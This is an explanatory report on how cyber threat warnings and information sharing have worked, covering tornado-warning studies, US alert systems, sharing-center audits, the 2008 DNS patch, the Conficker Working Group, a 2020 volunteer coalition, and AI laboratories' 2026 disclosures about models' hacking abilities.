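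CISA insists on evidence of attacks, which keeps false alarms rare but reduces lead time. The US National Weather Service makes the opposite choice with tornadoes and has decades of records on the results. Forecasters issue a warning for a particular area, usually for less than an hour, when they see rotation on radar or hear from a spotter. Staff later check whether a tornado touched down there.

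In a 2005 study, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter measured how the introduction of Doppler radar in the 1990s affected tornado warnings and casualties. After a local forecast office received the radar, the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35% to 60%, and the average lead time rose from 5.3 to 9.5 minutes. Expected deaths were 45% lower and injuries 40% lower, after adjusting for each tornado's strength and path. Because offices received the radar at different times, a nationwide change such as better hospitals is less likely to explain the drop.

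Longer lead times did not always reduce tornado deaths. In 2008 Simmons and Sutter found that deaths fell as lead time grew to about 15 minutes, but that longer lead times were associated with more deaths than no warning. The second result depended on a few very deadly tornadoes, so it may be due to chance. It may also be that people grew tired of waiting and left their shelters.

About three in four tornado warnings were false alarms. In 2009 Simmons and Sutter reported that similar tornadoes caused more casualties in areas with more false alarms. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were between 12% and 29% higher. They judged this effect to be about as large as the benefit of lead time, so forecasters could not save lives simply by issuing more warnings or fewer.

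The Weather Service still had to choose between reducing false alarms and warning of more tornadoes earlier. Harold Brooks and James Correia showed in 2018 that around 2012 forecasters began issuing warnings for shorter periods and apparently tried harder to avoid false alarms. False alarms fell, but so did lead time and the share of tornadoes detected.

Going to the basement during a tornado warning takes most families a few minutes, so by the cost-loss rule it is worth doing even if most warnings are false alarms. Shutting down a hospital's booking system is much more expensive, so warnings that recommend it would need to have far fewer false alarms to be worth following. Residents also find out the same evening whether a tornado warning was right, whereas an organization may not discover a break-in for months. Unlike a tornado, an attacker may also speed up in response to a warning.

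### The color-coded terrorism alerts

After the attacks of September 2001, the US government introduced a five-color scale, from green for low risk to red for severe, to tell the public how likely terrorism was. The scale was in use from March 2002 to 2011, and the national level never dropped below yellow, the middle color. Officials raised it to orange several times and used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain. The level for aviation then stayed at orange for more than four years.

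The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the system in 2004. The Department of Homeland Security had no written procedure for notifying other bodies of a change in the alert level, and some agencies and states learned of changes from the news. Agencies and states wanted to know what the threat was, where and when it might occur, and what to do. Many federal agencies told the auditors that their security was already so tight that an orange alert changed little, which means that a0, in the terms of the theory section, was already high.

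A review panel reported to the department in 2009 that the public was at best indifferent to the system and at worst had lost confidence in it. Neither review could determine how many attacks the alerts had prevented, if any. A month without an attack at orange alert did not show whether the alert had worked, and there were too few attacks to test this statistically, as researchers can with tornadoes.

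The color-coded alerts failed mainly because they told people to worry more without telling them what to do differently. A warning that AI models have become better at hacking can easily have the same fault. But a company's security staff can at least take general precautions, whereas a commuter could do almost nothing about an orange alert.

The system that replaced it in April 2011 was much stricter, requiring each alert to describe a particular threat, recommend steps and carry an expiry date. The department had issued no alerts under it by December 2015, when it added a looser kind of notice, called a bulletin, for threats it could describe only in general terms.

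## Audits and surveys of information sharing centers

Like the reviews of the color-coded alerts, audits of cyber information sharing rarely show whether a warning stopped an attack. An auditor can count a center's members and messages, time the messages, and check whether staff followed procedures. A survey can measure members' satisfaction. Most of this evidence concerns reach (r in the formula from the theory section). Little of it concerns the share of recipients who act in time (a1), and almost none concerns the share who would have acted without the warning (a0).

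Even simple message counts are hard to interpret, because a center that doubles its messages may have learned of twice as many threats or may have become less selective. Satisfaction surveys mostly capture the views of members who stayed and responded.

### The FBI's warning center

One early audit covers the National Infrastructure Protection Center (NIPC), the FBI office that Clinton's 1998 directive made into a national warning center. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2001), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 81 warnings from the center between 1998 and 2000. Most concerned attacks already under way. GAO found that few came before an attack, but did not give a number. Nine of the 81 warnings concerned a single threat, the ILOVEYOU virus of 2000 and its variants.

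GAO described two early warnings from the NIPC. In December 1999 the NIPC learned that someone was planting denial-of-service tools, which flood a target with traffic, on American computers. It issued its most urgent type of notice and gave administrators a program to find the tools. In April 2000 an investigation found 478 cases worldwide in which intruders had taken full control of a system to prepare such an attack. The NIPC warned the victims individually through FBI offices at home and abroad, and many had not known about the break-in. In both cases investigators could find evidence before an attack because the attackers had to prepare on other people's machines.

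Usually there was no such trace, or nobody at the NIPC could recognize it. GAO cited a Defense Department panel's estimate that the United States had needed more than four decades to learn the signs of a coming nuclear or conventional attack. Defense officials expected computer attacks to be harder to foresee, because a small, loose group can organize one without a visible bureaucracy like an army's. Analysts also had no standard terms for describing cyber threats and no agreed thresholds for judging how sophisticated an attack technique was, a kind of judgment that warnings about AI capabilities would also require.

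The NIPC was also understaffed, with 13 of the 24 analysts it thought it needed. Its watch unit averaged 12 people, but its goal of four on every 12-hour shift required about 17 full-time staff, before allowing for holidays or illness. Assessing a threat, deciding whether to warn and sending the warning could take several hours.

Some of the delay was deliberate, because the NIPC checked each report before alarming the public. Officials said that 20 to 30 new viruses appeared every day and that most did little damage. When a warning drew on secret intelligence, the analyst who wrote the original report had to approve a version with the sensitive details removed, sometimes after several drafts. Even so, on 18 occasions between March 1999 and October 2000, the NIPC issued warnings based on investigations that were still open.

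GAO could not tell whether the NIPC's 81 warnings had helped. The NIPC did not count visitors to its website or routinely ask recipients what they had done in response. Its officials said that they received many unsolicited comments, and that nobody can make potential victims receive a warning or act on it. They were right about that, but follow-up calls to a sample of recipients would have shown how many had acted.

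Industry was also supposed to send information to the NIPC. GAO told a Senate subcommittee in May 2001 that only one of the four existing ISACs, the one for electric power, both sent information to the NIPC and received it. Two others received information but sent none back, and the fourth had only just formed. GAO put more weight on a lack of trust and of agreed rules about what to report than on free riding, which would also explain the lack of sharing. The electric power industry had worked out such rules with the NIPC, which supports GAO's explanation, though one industry is not much evidence.

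### A sharing system that depended on one member at a time

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 required the Department of Homeland Security to build a way for companies to send it threat information. The department created Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service now run by CISA. Since 2016, AIS has passed indicators between participants' computers. Indicators are technical details of attacks, such as an internet address that an attacker has used. Participants also share defensive measures, such as a rule for blocking the attack.

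The Department of Homeland Security's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), has repeatedly reviewed CISA's automated system for sharing cyber threat information. Its 2024 audit found that participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022 and that the number of indicators shared fell by 93%, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. DHS OIG's follow-up, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives figures for each year.

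| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation and volume fell at very different rates. The number of participants halved between 2020 and 2021, but volume fell by only 18%. The next year, participants fell by 10% and volume by 92%. Most of that drop in volume came from a single federal agency, which had supplied about nine million items and stopped because of unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS.

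The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one participant. A cybersecurity platform joined in March and added more than four million items to each of the system's two main collections, or 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. If the yearly total adds the two collections together, everyone else supplied at most about 2.3 million items, and the total may count many of the platform's items twice. The 2024 figure is therefore weak evidence that companies in general had become more willing to share.

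CISA did little to keep participants in AIS. The Record reports that the agency paused promotion of the service in May 2022 without explanation, and that at least one major organization learned of it only through its own research. The auditors tried to interview CISA's senior leaders about the decision but could not.

The volume of sharing also doesn't measure the quality of what is shared. An earlier audit by DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA made limited progress in improving the information in 2019 and 2020, when participation was rising to its peak. In 2026, ISAC leaders raised the concern that automated submissions were lowering the quality of shared data. A computer can easily send a thousand indicators, but an analyst may have to work out which ones matter. The PHP security team had the same problem with the large number of invalid reports it received.

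In December 2023, CISA shut down the special systems it had used to share classified indicators with companies. According to the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), CISA concluded that the technology and labor cost more than any assumed successes could justify.

For its 2025 audit, DHS OIG asked 135 organizations what they thought of AIS. Ten replied, all of them private, and the non-federal participants the auditors interviewed called the system useful and effective. Since AIS had only 105 participants in 2024, some of the 135 had probably already left, and those who had left presumably thought less of it. With a reply rate of 7%, the praise is almost worthless as evidence of what participants in general think.

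The joint report by the inspectors general of seven departments and agencies was also favorable, concluding that sharing had improved during 2023 and 2024 and that agencies generally shared in a "timely and adequate manner". But it defined timely as in real time or as quickly as operationally possible. An agency that needs three weeks to clear a warning could meet that standard even if the attack came in the first week. The report is reasonable evidence that agencies complied with the Act, which is what the inspectors were checking.

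### No accepted measure of results

People outside the agencies gave a less favorable account of how quickly threat information was shared. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) drew on interviews with 14 federal agencies and seven other bodies, including the ISACs for electricity and for state and local governments. Representatives of one of the seven said that the FBI had briefed them on a threat about five months after it was identified. The auditors asked open questions, counted how many organizations mentioned each difficulty, and reported the six difficulties that at least seven organizations had raised. This method can show that a complaint is common but not how much harm the problem does.

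GAO also found that the White House's plan for improving information sharing included no measures of results. It recommended that the National Cyber Director, the president's adviser on cybersecurity, add some. The director's office accepted the finding but rejected the recommendation. According to HSToday, the office said that the field had no validated measures of this kind and that developing them would probably take years of research. By December 2024 the office was planning to include such measures in a later version, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

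None of these audits compared security incidents among ISAC members with incidents at similar nonmembers, so none can show that membership leads to fewer or shorter incidents. A sound comparison would be difficult because organizations that join are probably more careful to begin with, like the site owners who signed up for Google's Search Console. Members may also detect more break-ins because of what the center tells them, which would make membership look harmful.

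Serious incidents are also rare. Suppose 5% of local governments suffer one each year and membership reduces this to 4%, a valuable improvement. Researchers would need about 6,700 members and as many comparable non-members to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Repair speed would be easier to study, because almost every organization has flaws to fix and scans can detect many of them.

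### When membership stopped being free

The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, runs the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments. MS-ISAC had about 18,000 members when its federal funding ended on 30 September 2025. According to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025), the federal government had helped fund it for more than 20 years. MS-ISAC then began charging fees, which tested how much its members valued it.

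Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) reported in February that 16 states and territories had bought membership or were close to it. Another eight states had paid only for their own agencies, and about 3,000 individual government organizations had joined. The count of 16 was optimistic, since it included Vermont, which the center did not announce as the 13th state to buy membership until July.

The Center for Internet Security's *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* reports that membership had passed 5,000 by the middle of the year. At most about 28% of the old members had therefore stayed, and fewer if some of the 5,000 are new. GovTech reports that Texas bought a statewide membership, running through November 2026, and that more than 1,500 Texas government bodies had already belonged to MS-ISAC. If MS-ISAC counts all of them, they make up about 30% of its members, although they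 did not individually decide to pay for membership.

John Gilligan, who runs the Center for Internet Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that keeping almost half of the state members was a "huge success" given the short notice and the poor state of public budgets (*MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*). The center had 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million, of which 254 received free or discounted membership. Thousands of other governments had neither paid nor canceled, and the center had begun to remove them, starting with those that used few of its services. So the old figure of 18,000 probably included many governments that seldom read its warnings.

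Federal rules also discouraged some governments from paying. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which administers cybersecurity grants to states and localities, at first barred recipients from spending the money on the center's services. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) reports that in July FEMA allowed them to buy individual services but not a membership that bundled several. The center has since announced, in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, that grants can pay for membership. In June, Senator Mark Warner proposed restoring the center's own federal funding, according to GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026). Some of the governments that left may therefore return.

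The effect of losing about 13,000 members depends on how many of them used the center's warnings. In the notification experiments, a warning typically raised the share of recipients who acted by ten percentage points. At that rate, each warning would now protect about 1,300 fewer governments if all the lost members had read the warnings, or about 130 fewer if only one in ten had. Both figures are probably too high for a general advisory, because the emails in the experiments named a flaw in the recipient's own system. Former members can also still read the advisories that the center posts publicly.

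The statewide purchases make a better natural experiment than the overall drop in membership. A town in Texas could belong for free because the state had bought membership, while a similar town in a state that did not buy it had to pay. Researchers could scan both towns and compare how quickly they repair the next few flaws added to the KEV list. States that bought membership may care more about security, so the researchers would also need repair rates from before October 2025.

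One possible source of such data has become less complete. SC Media reports that grant recipients no longer have to fill in the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, a security self-assessment, although FEMA may require a different one later. The center is gathering some evidence through a pilot program with OpenAI, launched in September 2026, in which state and local bodies will use AI to find and rank weaknesses in their systems, according to the Center for Internet Security (2026). It plans to publish guidance and lessons learned. Scanning a similar group of governments outside the pilot would show whether participants repaired more weaknesses.

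### The 2015 Act and what happened when it lapsed

The 2015 Act protects American companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share threat indicators with the federal government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). They must follow set procedures and remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Sharing is voluntary. The Act therefore addresses the legal risks that the Congressional Research Service listed, but not free riding or the fear of losing customers.

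The Act expired on 30 September 2025, the day the multi-state center's federal funding ended, and a government shutdown began the next day. Congress has since revived the Act through short-term funding laws. One extended it to 30 January 2026, and the latest extends it to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

Roll Call describes wide support in both parties for a ten-year renewal of the cyber threat-sharing law. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it because he wants the bill to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November banks, utilities and other industries asked lawmakers to use the annual defense bill to extend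 the law's protections through 2035.

Before the Act expired, CISA officials told DHS OIG that a lapse would probably reduce the volume of indicators. The evidence since then does not support that forecast. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call a year later that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. Daniel wants the Act renewed, so he had little reason to play down the damage. He did think the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations that had not yet started to share, an effect that would be hard to see in an alliance of companies already committed to sharing.

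The lapse also gives little evidence of what would happen if the Act expired permanently. Companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the protections, and one Senate bill would have made them retroactive. Existing contracts and habits would have kept many companies sharing information for a few weeks.

AIS figures for 2025 would not settle the matter either. Volume fell by 92% between 2021 and 2022 with the Act fully in force, so a drop in late 2025 could simply reflect the loss of one large contributor. The shutdown and the end of the multi-state center's funding could also have reduced sharing then. Daniel noted that CISA also issued fewer alerts over the year and that the government did less analysis of newly cataloged flaws, but he blamed staff and budget cuts for both, not the Act's uncertain status.

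It is less clear how far the Act covers news about AI. It protects technical information about threats, including methods of exploiting a weakness. Daniel thought the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but wanted to add items such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on the original's answers. The Act probably covers a company that reports how an AI model broke into its server, but it may not cover one that tells its competitors that a new model seems able to break into servers like theirs, because that warning doesn't describe a particular attack. A cautious lawyer might advise the company not to share it.

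A closed meeting might be a better place for that conversation. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council let companies and officials discuss such matters in private until the Department of Homeland Security disbanded it in 2025. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, dates from July 2026 and lacks the old council's liability protection. Companies can still take part, but a company that wants to describe a weakness shared by its whole industry now has more reason to wait until it has a specific attack to report.

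## Expert groups formed during past emergencies

Competing companies have sometimes told one another about a shared weakness without the legal protection that the 2015 Act now gives them. In 2008, makers of rival products met in secret to repair a fault that most of the products shared. Their group and two later ones left enough records to compare.

### The internet's naming system, 2008

The nameservers described earlier are part of the Domain Name System (DNS). Home computers usually reach them through a resolver, a server run by their internet provider, which asks for a site's numerical address and stores the answer for a while. If an attacker gets a resolver to store a false address for a bank, everyone who uses that resolver to reach the bank goes to a fake site instead. In 2008 the main defense of most resolvers was to accept an answer only if it carried the right query number, out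 of 65,536 possibilities.

Attackers could try to guess the number, but after a failed attempt they normally had to wait for the stored answer to expire. Early that year Dan Kaminsky, a researcher at the security firm IOActive, found a way to avoid the wait. An attacker could ask the resolver for a series of random names, getting a new guess with each one, and hide the false address in the extra data that comes with an answer. Faber (2008), in *Responsible Disclosure*, a CERT/CC case study, called this more a new technique than a vulnerability. Kaminsky explained in eWeek's *DNS Flaw Leaves Major Internet Security Hole* that it worked on nearly everyone's software because the software was doing what its designers intended.

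Kaminsky first convinced Paul Vixie, a leading DNS engineer. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*, this took less than a minute, and Vixie then asked him never to repeat the explanation over an ordinary cell phone. CERT/CC made its first contacts on 19 March. On 31 March, 16 researchers met at Microsoft's campus in Redmond, Washington, and agreed to release patches on the same day.

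Several people in the room worked for companies that could write the repair themselves. The patch would make resolvers send each question from a random port instead of always using the same one. An attacker would then have to guess the port as well, which cut the chance of success on each try from one in 65,536 to about one in a billion. CERT/CC contacted about 150 other vendors, first asking whether they had written their own DNS software, without giving details, and later sending the details and the date. But "not everyone" was alerted, according to slides from the Internet Systems Consortium (2008), which maintains widely used DNS software.

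The vendors released their patches on 8 July. Kaminsky planned to withhold the details until a conference in early August, which would have given owners about 30 days to install them. The details had stayed secret for 14 weeks before the release, but on 21 July, 13 days after it, somebody published them by accident and withdrew them too late. Two days later, a working attack appeared in Metasploit, a free toolkit for breaking into systems. Faber dates the first confirmed attacks to 30 July, 22 days after the patches came out, and many owners needed longer than that.

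| Systems counted | Share vulnerable at first | Share vulnerable later |
|---|---|---|
| Home computers (Faber) | 70% | 47% after the first weekend |
| Organizations' servers (Faber) | 62% | about 25% after a month |
| Busy Austrian resolvers | 66% on 21 July | 62% on 27 July |
| The same, weighted by number of queries | 50% on 21 July | 42% on 27 July |

The Austrian figures come from that country's national CERT. A CERT usually cannot check whether anyone followed its advice, but the company that runs Austria's .at domain also runs this one. Lendl and Kaplan (2008), in *Patching Nameservers*, could therefore use queries arriving at a .at server to see which resolvers had begun to vary their ports. The CERT had also warned every Austrian internet provider directly. The leak, the attack code and wide press coverage followed in the days after 21 July, but Lendl's update to *Patching Nameservers*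 (2008) shows that only another 4% of busy resolvers left the unpatched group in six days.

Kaminsky was more positive at the August conference, where he described a "remarkable amount of uptake" and said that 70% of Fortune 500 companies had at least tested (Jackson, 2008, *DNS May Be Patched, but Danger Still Lurks*). Big American companies may well have moved faster than the average Austrian server owner. But Lendl and Kaplan cite an outside analysis of results from the test on Kaminsky's own website, which had found the same slow pace in July.

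The group's only job was finished once the patches and the details were out. Faber described the random port as an interim fix. It makes forgery much harder, but a resolver still cannot tell a lucky forgery from a genuine answer.

### The Conficker Working Group, 2009

Microsoft patched a serious Windows flaw on 23 October 2008, ahead of its usual monthly schedule because attackers were already using it. Four weeks later the Conficker worm began to spread among unpatched machines. The fullest account of what followed is *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report by the Rendon Group, a consultancy, for the Department of Homeland Security. It cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

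Conficker's author controlled infected machines through domain names. Every day, each machine computed the same new list of 250 names and checked each one for instructions, so the author only had to register one. Researchers who had worked out the formula could compute the list in advance and register the names first.

Nobody appointed the group that blocked Conficker's domain names. A few researchers were already buying the names by hand when the Shadowserver Foundation, a security nonprofit, started an email list on 28 January. Around the same time, T.J. Campana of Microsoft asked Rodney Joffe of Neustar, which operated the .biz domain, to block Conficker's names there. Joffe asked ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, to waive its fees. ICANN said it had never received such a request, and agreed. The core members met in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February, at a conference planned before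 anyone knew the worm's scale. By 12 February, 12 weeks after the worm appeared and 15 days after the email list began, the members had registered every Conficker name for the next ten days. Microsoft announced the group that day and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author.

The group's strength came from its membership. Three companies ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz, and all three took part. China's registry agreed sooner than members had expected to block names in .cn. Infected machines that tried to contact the worm's author instead reached servers that recorded where the calls came from. This cut the author off even from machines whose owners had never heard of Conficker, but it did not remove the worm.

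The group depended on others for everything else. It wanted internet providers to notify infected customers, and it wanted owners to patch and clean their machines. After late February it also needed help from the registries of more than 100 countries, because the author had released a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day, many of them under national domains. The group had less than three weeks to prepare for 1 April, when that version would start contacting those domains. ICANN had never tried to reach all the national registries in an emergency, and one registry accused ICANN of making threats. A few said their laws did not allow them to help, but the vast majority cooperated.

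On 10 and 17 March, members failed to block two domain names (three, according to another passage of the report), and the worm's author used the gaps to upgrade infected machines. Nearly a million machines ended up with the new version. On 1 April, after weeks of alarming television coverage, the blocks held and nothing happened. Members had told reporters they expected nothing dramatic that day. A week later the worm's author used the new version's other feature, which let infected machines pass updates directly to one another, to install a program that sold fake antivirus software. It removed itself on 3 May.

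Each upgraded machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so a single name the group missed would have reached about one machine in 100, whereas a missed name among the original 250 could reach every infected machine that was switched on. The members therefore reasonably thought the older versions mattered more, even though the new one got more attention.

The Conficker Working Group failed almost completely to clean up infected computers. At the end of 2009, at least five million still had the older versions of the worm, and one member called the clean-up effort an "absolute failure". Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million infected machines six years later. According to The Register (2015), which lists programs in Australia, Germany and Ireland, they saw no evidence that the leading national clean-up campaigns had helped. Differences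 between countries, such as how many people used unlicensed software, explained much of the variation in infection levels. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) describes security staff who still find old infections of this type on the Windows machines that run industrial equipment.

The members also criticized the US government. One summed up its part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", which is too harsh, because an FBI agent attended the Atlanta meeting and federal money paid for SRI International's analysis of the worm, which the group relied on. But US-CERT staff joined the email list only in mid-March, and most members who commented said information went to the government and did not come back. Some found their own research copied word for word into classified briefings without credit. This was risky because an official who saw the same hasty analysis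 from two apparent sources might think somebody had confirmed it. Members disagreed about what they wanted from the government. Some thought American leadership would have made it harder to get other countries' help, and several wanted to be sure that antitrust law would not reach companies cooperating against a threat.

The group continued after the emergency because many machines were still infected, and it had never decided how or when to stop. Most members were volunteers with full-time jobs, and many were exhausted. By late 2009, some national registries had said they would no longer block domain names for the newer version of Conficker. Interviewees thought that two to five paid staff would have helped with the daily work. The effort may also have caused harm that a count of blocked domain names would miss. One interviewee blamed it for the growth of Zeus, a program that stole banking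 details, "because we were all working on Conficker".

### The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, 2020

Joshua Saxe, a security specialist at the firm Sophos, opened a workspace on the chat service Slack on 19 March 2020, eight days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Criminals were already using the disease as bait to commit fraud and steal passwords. Anyone could join the workspace, which gained 1,500 members in its first week and had more than 4,000 within three months. The group published its first blocklist of harmful domain names ten days after it started.

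The group could do little more than publish. Members collected and checked suspect names, wrote weekly advisories and held online meetings. The founders asked volunteers and security companies to contribute names and everyone else to use the free list.

For *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined the workspace openly as researchers and tracked the list. Only 47 members contributed names through the coalition's main sharing tool, and ten of them made 90% of the contributions. Of these names, 5.14% reached the list, where they made up about 1% of the entries. Most of the rest came from security companies.

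The checking process discarded most of the volunteers' work. At first people checked names by hand. From mid-April the coalition relied on VirusTotal, a service that runs a name past dozens of commercial scanners, and automatically accepted any name that at least ten of them flagged. Volunteers were supposed to review names with fewer flags, but Krebs on Security (2020) reported in April that the coalition was handling more than 100 million pieces of data a day, far more than volunteers could read. Only 21 to 23 of the scanners flagged more than 5% of the listed names, so in practice a name needed flags from about half of those scanners. New scams, which the coalition existed to catch, were the least likely to be accepted.

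The list drifted away from the pandemic as a result. Before the change, up to 73% of its domain names contained words related to COVID-19 in one of 15 languages. Afterwards the share never rose above 3.6%, and names containing "whatsapp" were more common. A looser filter would have caught more pandemic abuse, but it would also have listed more legitimate sites, and companies soon stop using a list that blocks many harmless sites. Bouwman and colleagues visited 250 newly listed names from the coalition and 250 from a separate COVID-19 list by the company DomainTools. They found visible pandemic abuse on 6% of the DomainTools sites, compared with 2% of the coalition's, but 13% of the DomainTools sites were legitimate, compared with 1% of the coalition's.

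To judge what the list added, the study compared it with existing defenses. A registry, a registrar (a company that sells domain names) or Google's browser warnings had acted first on 58.4% of the 46,832 names, and on 25.1% of those with pandemic words. The list was therefore ahead on about 19,500 names, roughly 920 of which were visibly about the pandemic. Even those counts are probably too high, because 71% of newly listed names did not load when the researchers visited them within four hours, and hosting companies may already have removed some of the sites without the study's other measurements detecting it.

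More than 60,000 internet addresses had downloaded the list by May, though nobody knows how many organizations that represents. The most important user was probably Quad9, a free resolver that blocks harmful domain names. Before 6 May it blocked as few as 30% of the names on the list. It then adopted the list and blocked nearly all of them, which protected even those Quad9 users who didn't know the coalition existed.

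Activity in the workspace peaked within two weeks of its founding. A tool that let any member check names arrived in June, too late to make a difference. The list last changed in December 2020, and two months later the coalition said it was in "low battery mode". Saxe later said that it had plenty of volunteer energy but lacked the "organizational machinery" to use it.

### Choke points and readers

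| Group | How quickly it acted | What members controlled | What owners still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming system, 2008 | Patches 14 weeks after the first meeting | The code of the main DNS products | Install the patch |
| Conficker, 2009 | Names blocked about two weeks after the email list began | Registration of domain names | Remove the worm |
| COVID-19 coalition, 2020 | First list in ten days | Its own list | Find the list and use it |

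The coalition was the quickest to produce something, partly because it didn't need anyone's permission, but it also had the least power. The Conficker group controlled a choke point where a few people's decisions determined what happened to everyone else's machines, so it could disarm millions of computers without their owners doing anything. A group that can only publish depends on its readers to act, as the April 2026 briefing on AI hacking did.

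In the 2008 DNS repair, vendors controlled the patch, but the owners of resolvers still had to install it, and in Austria most had not done so after nearly three weeks. Microsoft had the same control over the flaw that Conficker used, and patched it a month before the worm appeared, but this did not prevent the outbreak. For the DNS patch, the important decisions about installation belonged to large internet providers, because one engineer at a large provider could protect more people than hundreds of administrators at small firms. By 27 July, Austrian owners had patched 20% of busy resolvers, but these accounted for 36% of the queries because some of the biggest providers had acted early.

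Srizbi, a network of infected computers that sent spam, lost its control servers in late 2008. The security firm FireEye then registered the domain names that the infected machines would try next. This method, which also worked against Conficker, held for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford it and the criminals took the machines back. The method is evidently not enough if one company has to pay for it alone. Even Conficker's first version would have required registering more than 90,000 names a year, so ICANN's decision to waive its fees and the registries' willingness to work for free mattered as much as the technique.

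The campaign in *Don't Get Hijacked* is the opposite exception. Its researchers had no control themselves and had to persuade CERTs to help. Nearly all of the 381,965 vulnerable domains became safe, although owners repaired only about half of the nameservers. Persuasion probably worked because a few operators were each responsible for thousands of domains.

The number of people who must act for each person protected therefore explains these cases better than whether a group had formal control. That number was low for blocking Conficker's domain names and for Quad9, and high for cleaning infected computers one at a time and for finding hidden copies of the Log4j software vulnerable to Log4Shell. A group without formal control can still look for the few people who have the power to act on its warnings. The CTI League, another volunteer group from 2020, did this by using members' contacts at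 internet companies to shut down fraudulent sites, though Krebs on Security does not report how many.

### Histories written by the people in them

All three groups are well known, and the success rate among recorded cases is probably higher than the rate among all such groups. Groups that met, warned a few companies and gave up would seldom have left a report. Even Srizbi's brief containment is remembered largely because it came just before Conficker.

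Participants also wrote much of the record. The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Conficker group, who then reviewed the draft and helped write its recommendations. The report was finished in June 2010 but came out only months later, according to Route Fifty (2011). ICANN (2010) published a chronology by its own security team. Both accounts are candid about mistakes, but people who spent their weekends on a project have a motive to think that it mattered. People can also draw opposite conclusions from figures. Faber, whose organization had coordinated the 2008 repair, found that up to a quarter of machines were still vulnerable after a month and concluded that responsible disclosure had worked. Lendl and Kaplan, who had only received the advisory, called their own outlook "grim".

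Nobody can observe what would have happened without these groups, but there is some indirect evidence for Conficker. The worm's author took advantage of both gaps in March, which strongly suggests that the blocks were stopping someone who was trying to get through. But when the author regained control of at least several hundred thousand machines in April, the result was a month of fake antivirus software. Some members thought the publicity had scared the author off, while others thought the worm was never meant for anything worse. If the latter are right, the Working Group prevented much less harm than its members had feared.

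The coalition's record is better in this respect because Bouwman and colleagues could check when other defenses acted on the same names. Their comparison shows how much earlier the coalition listed those names, but not whether the list protected anyone from fraud.

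## What AI laboratories disclosed about capability jumps in 2026

Kaminsky found the DNS fault from outside the companies that made the software, because anyone could run it. Nobody outside an AI company can do the same with an unreleased model. The developer has the model weeks or months before customers do, can compare its scores with those of earlier models, and needs the results to decide on a release. The first evidence of a capability jump therefore usually comes from the developer's own tests. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI said its coming Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

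A laboratory can still miss a jump, because it finds only the abilities it thinks to test. Its tests also can't show what defenders had planned for.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after about a month of internal testing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as a general-purpose model that was "strikingly capable at computer security tasks".

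Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* reports that testers gave Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the same flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code sent by websites. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181, and in 29 other attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, which is usually a large step towards running an attacker's code.

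The 181 figure counts successful attempts, not distinct flaws. An attacker who breaks the JavaScript engine is also normally still confined by the sandbox, a barrier the browser puts around each page. But both models faced the same task, so the choice of test can't easily explain the difference between them. Anthropic also said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and browser.

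The test does not show how Mythos Preview compared with other companies' models. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the common belief that Mythos Preview was better than those models at finding flaws. He could be right even though it was far ahead of Opus 4.6. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, also for a small set of companies. If rivals were that close, defenders had much less time than Anthropic's restrictions might suggest.

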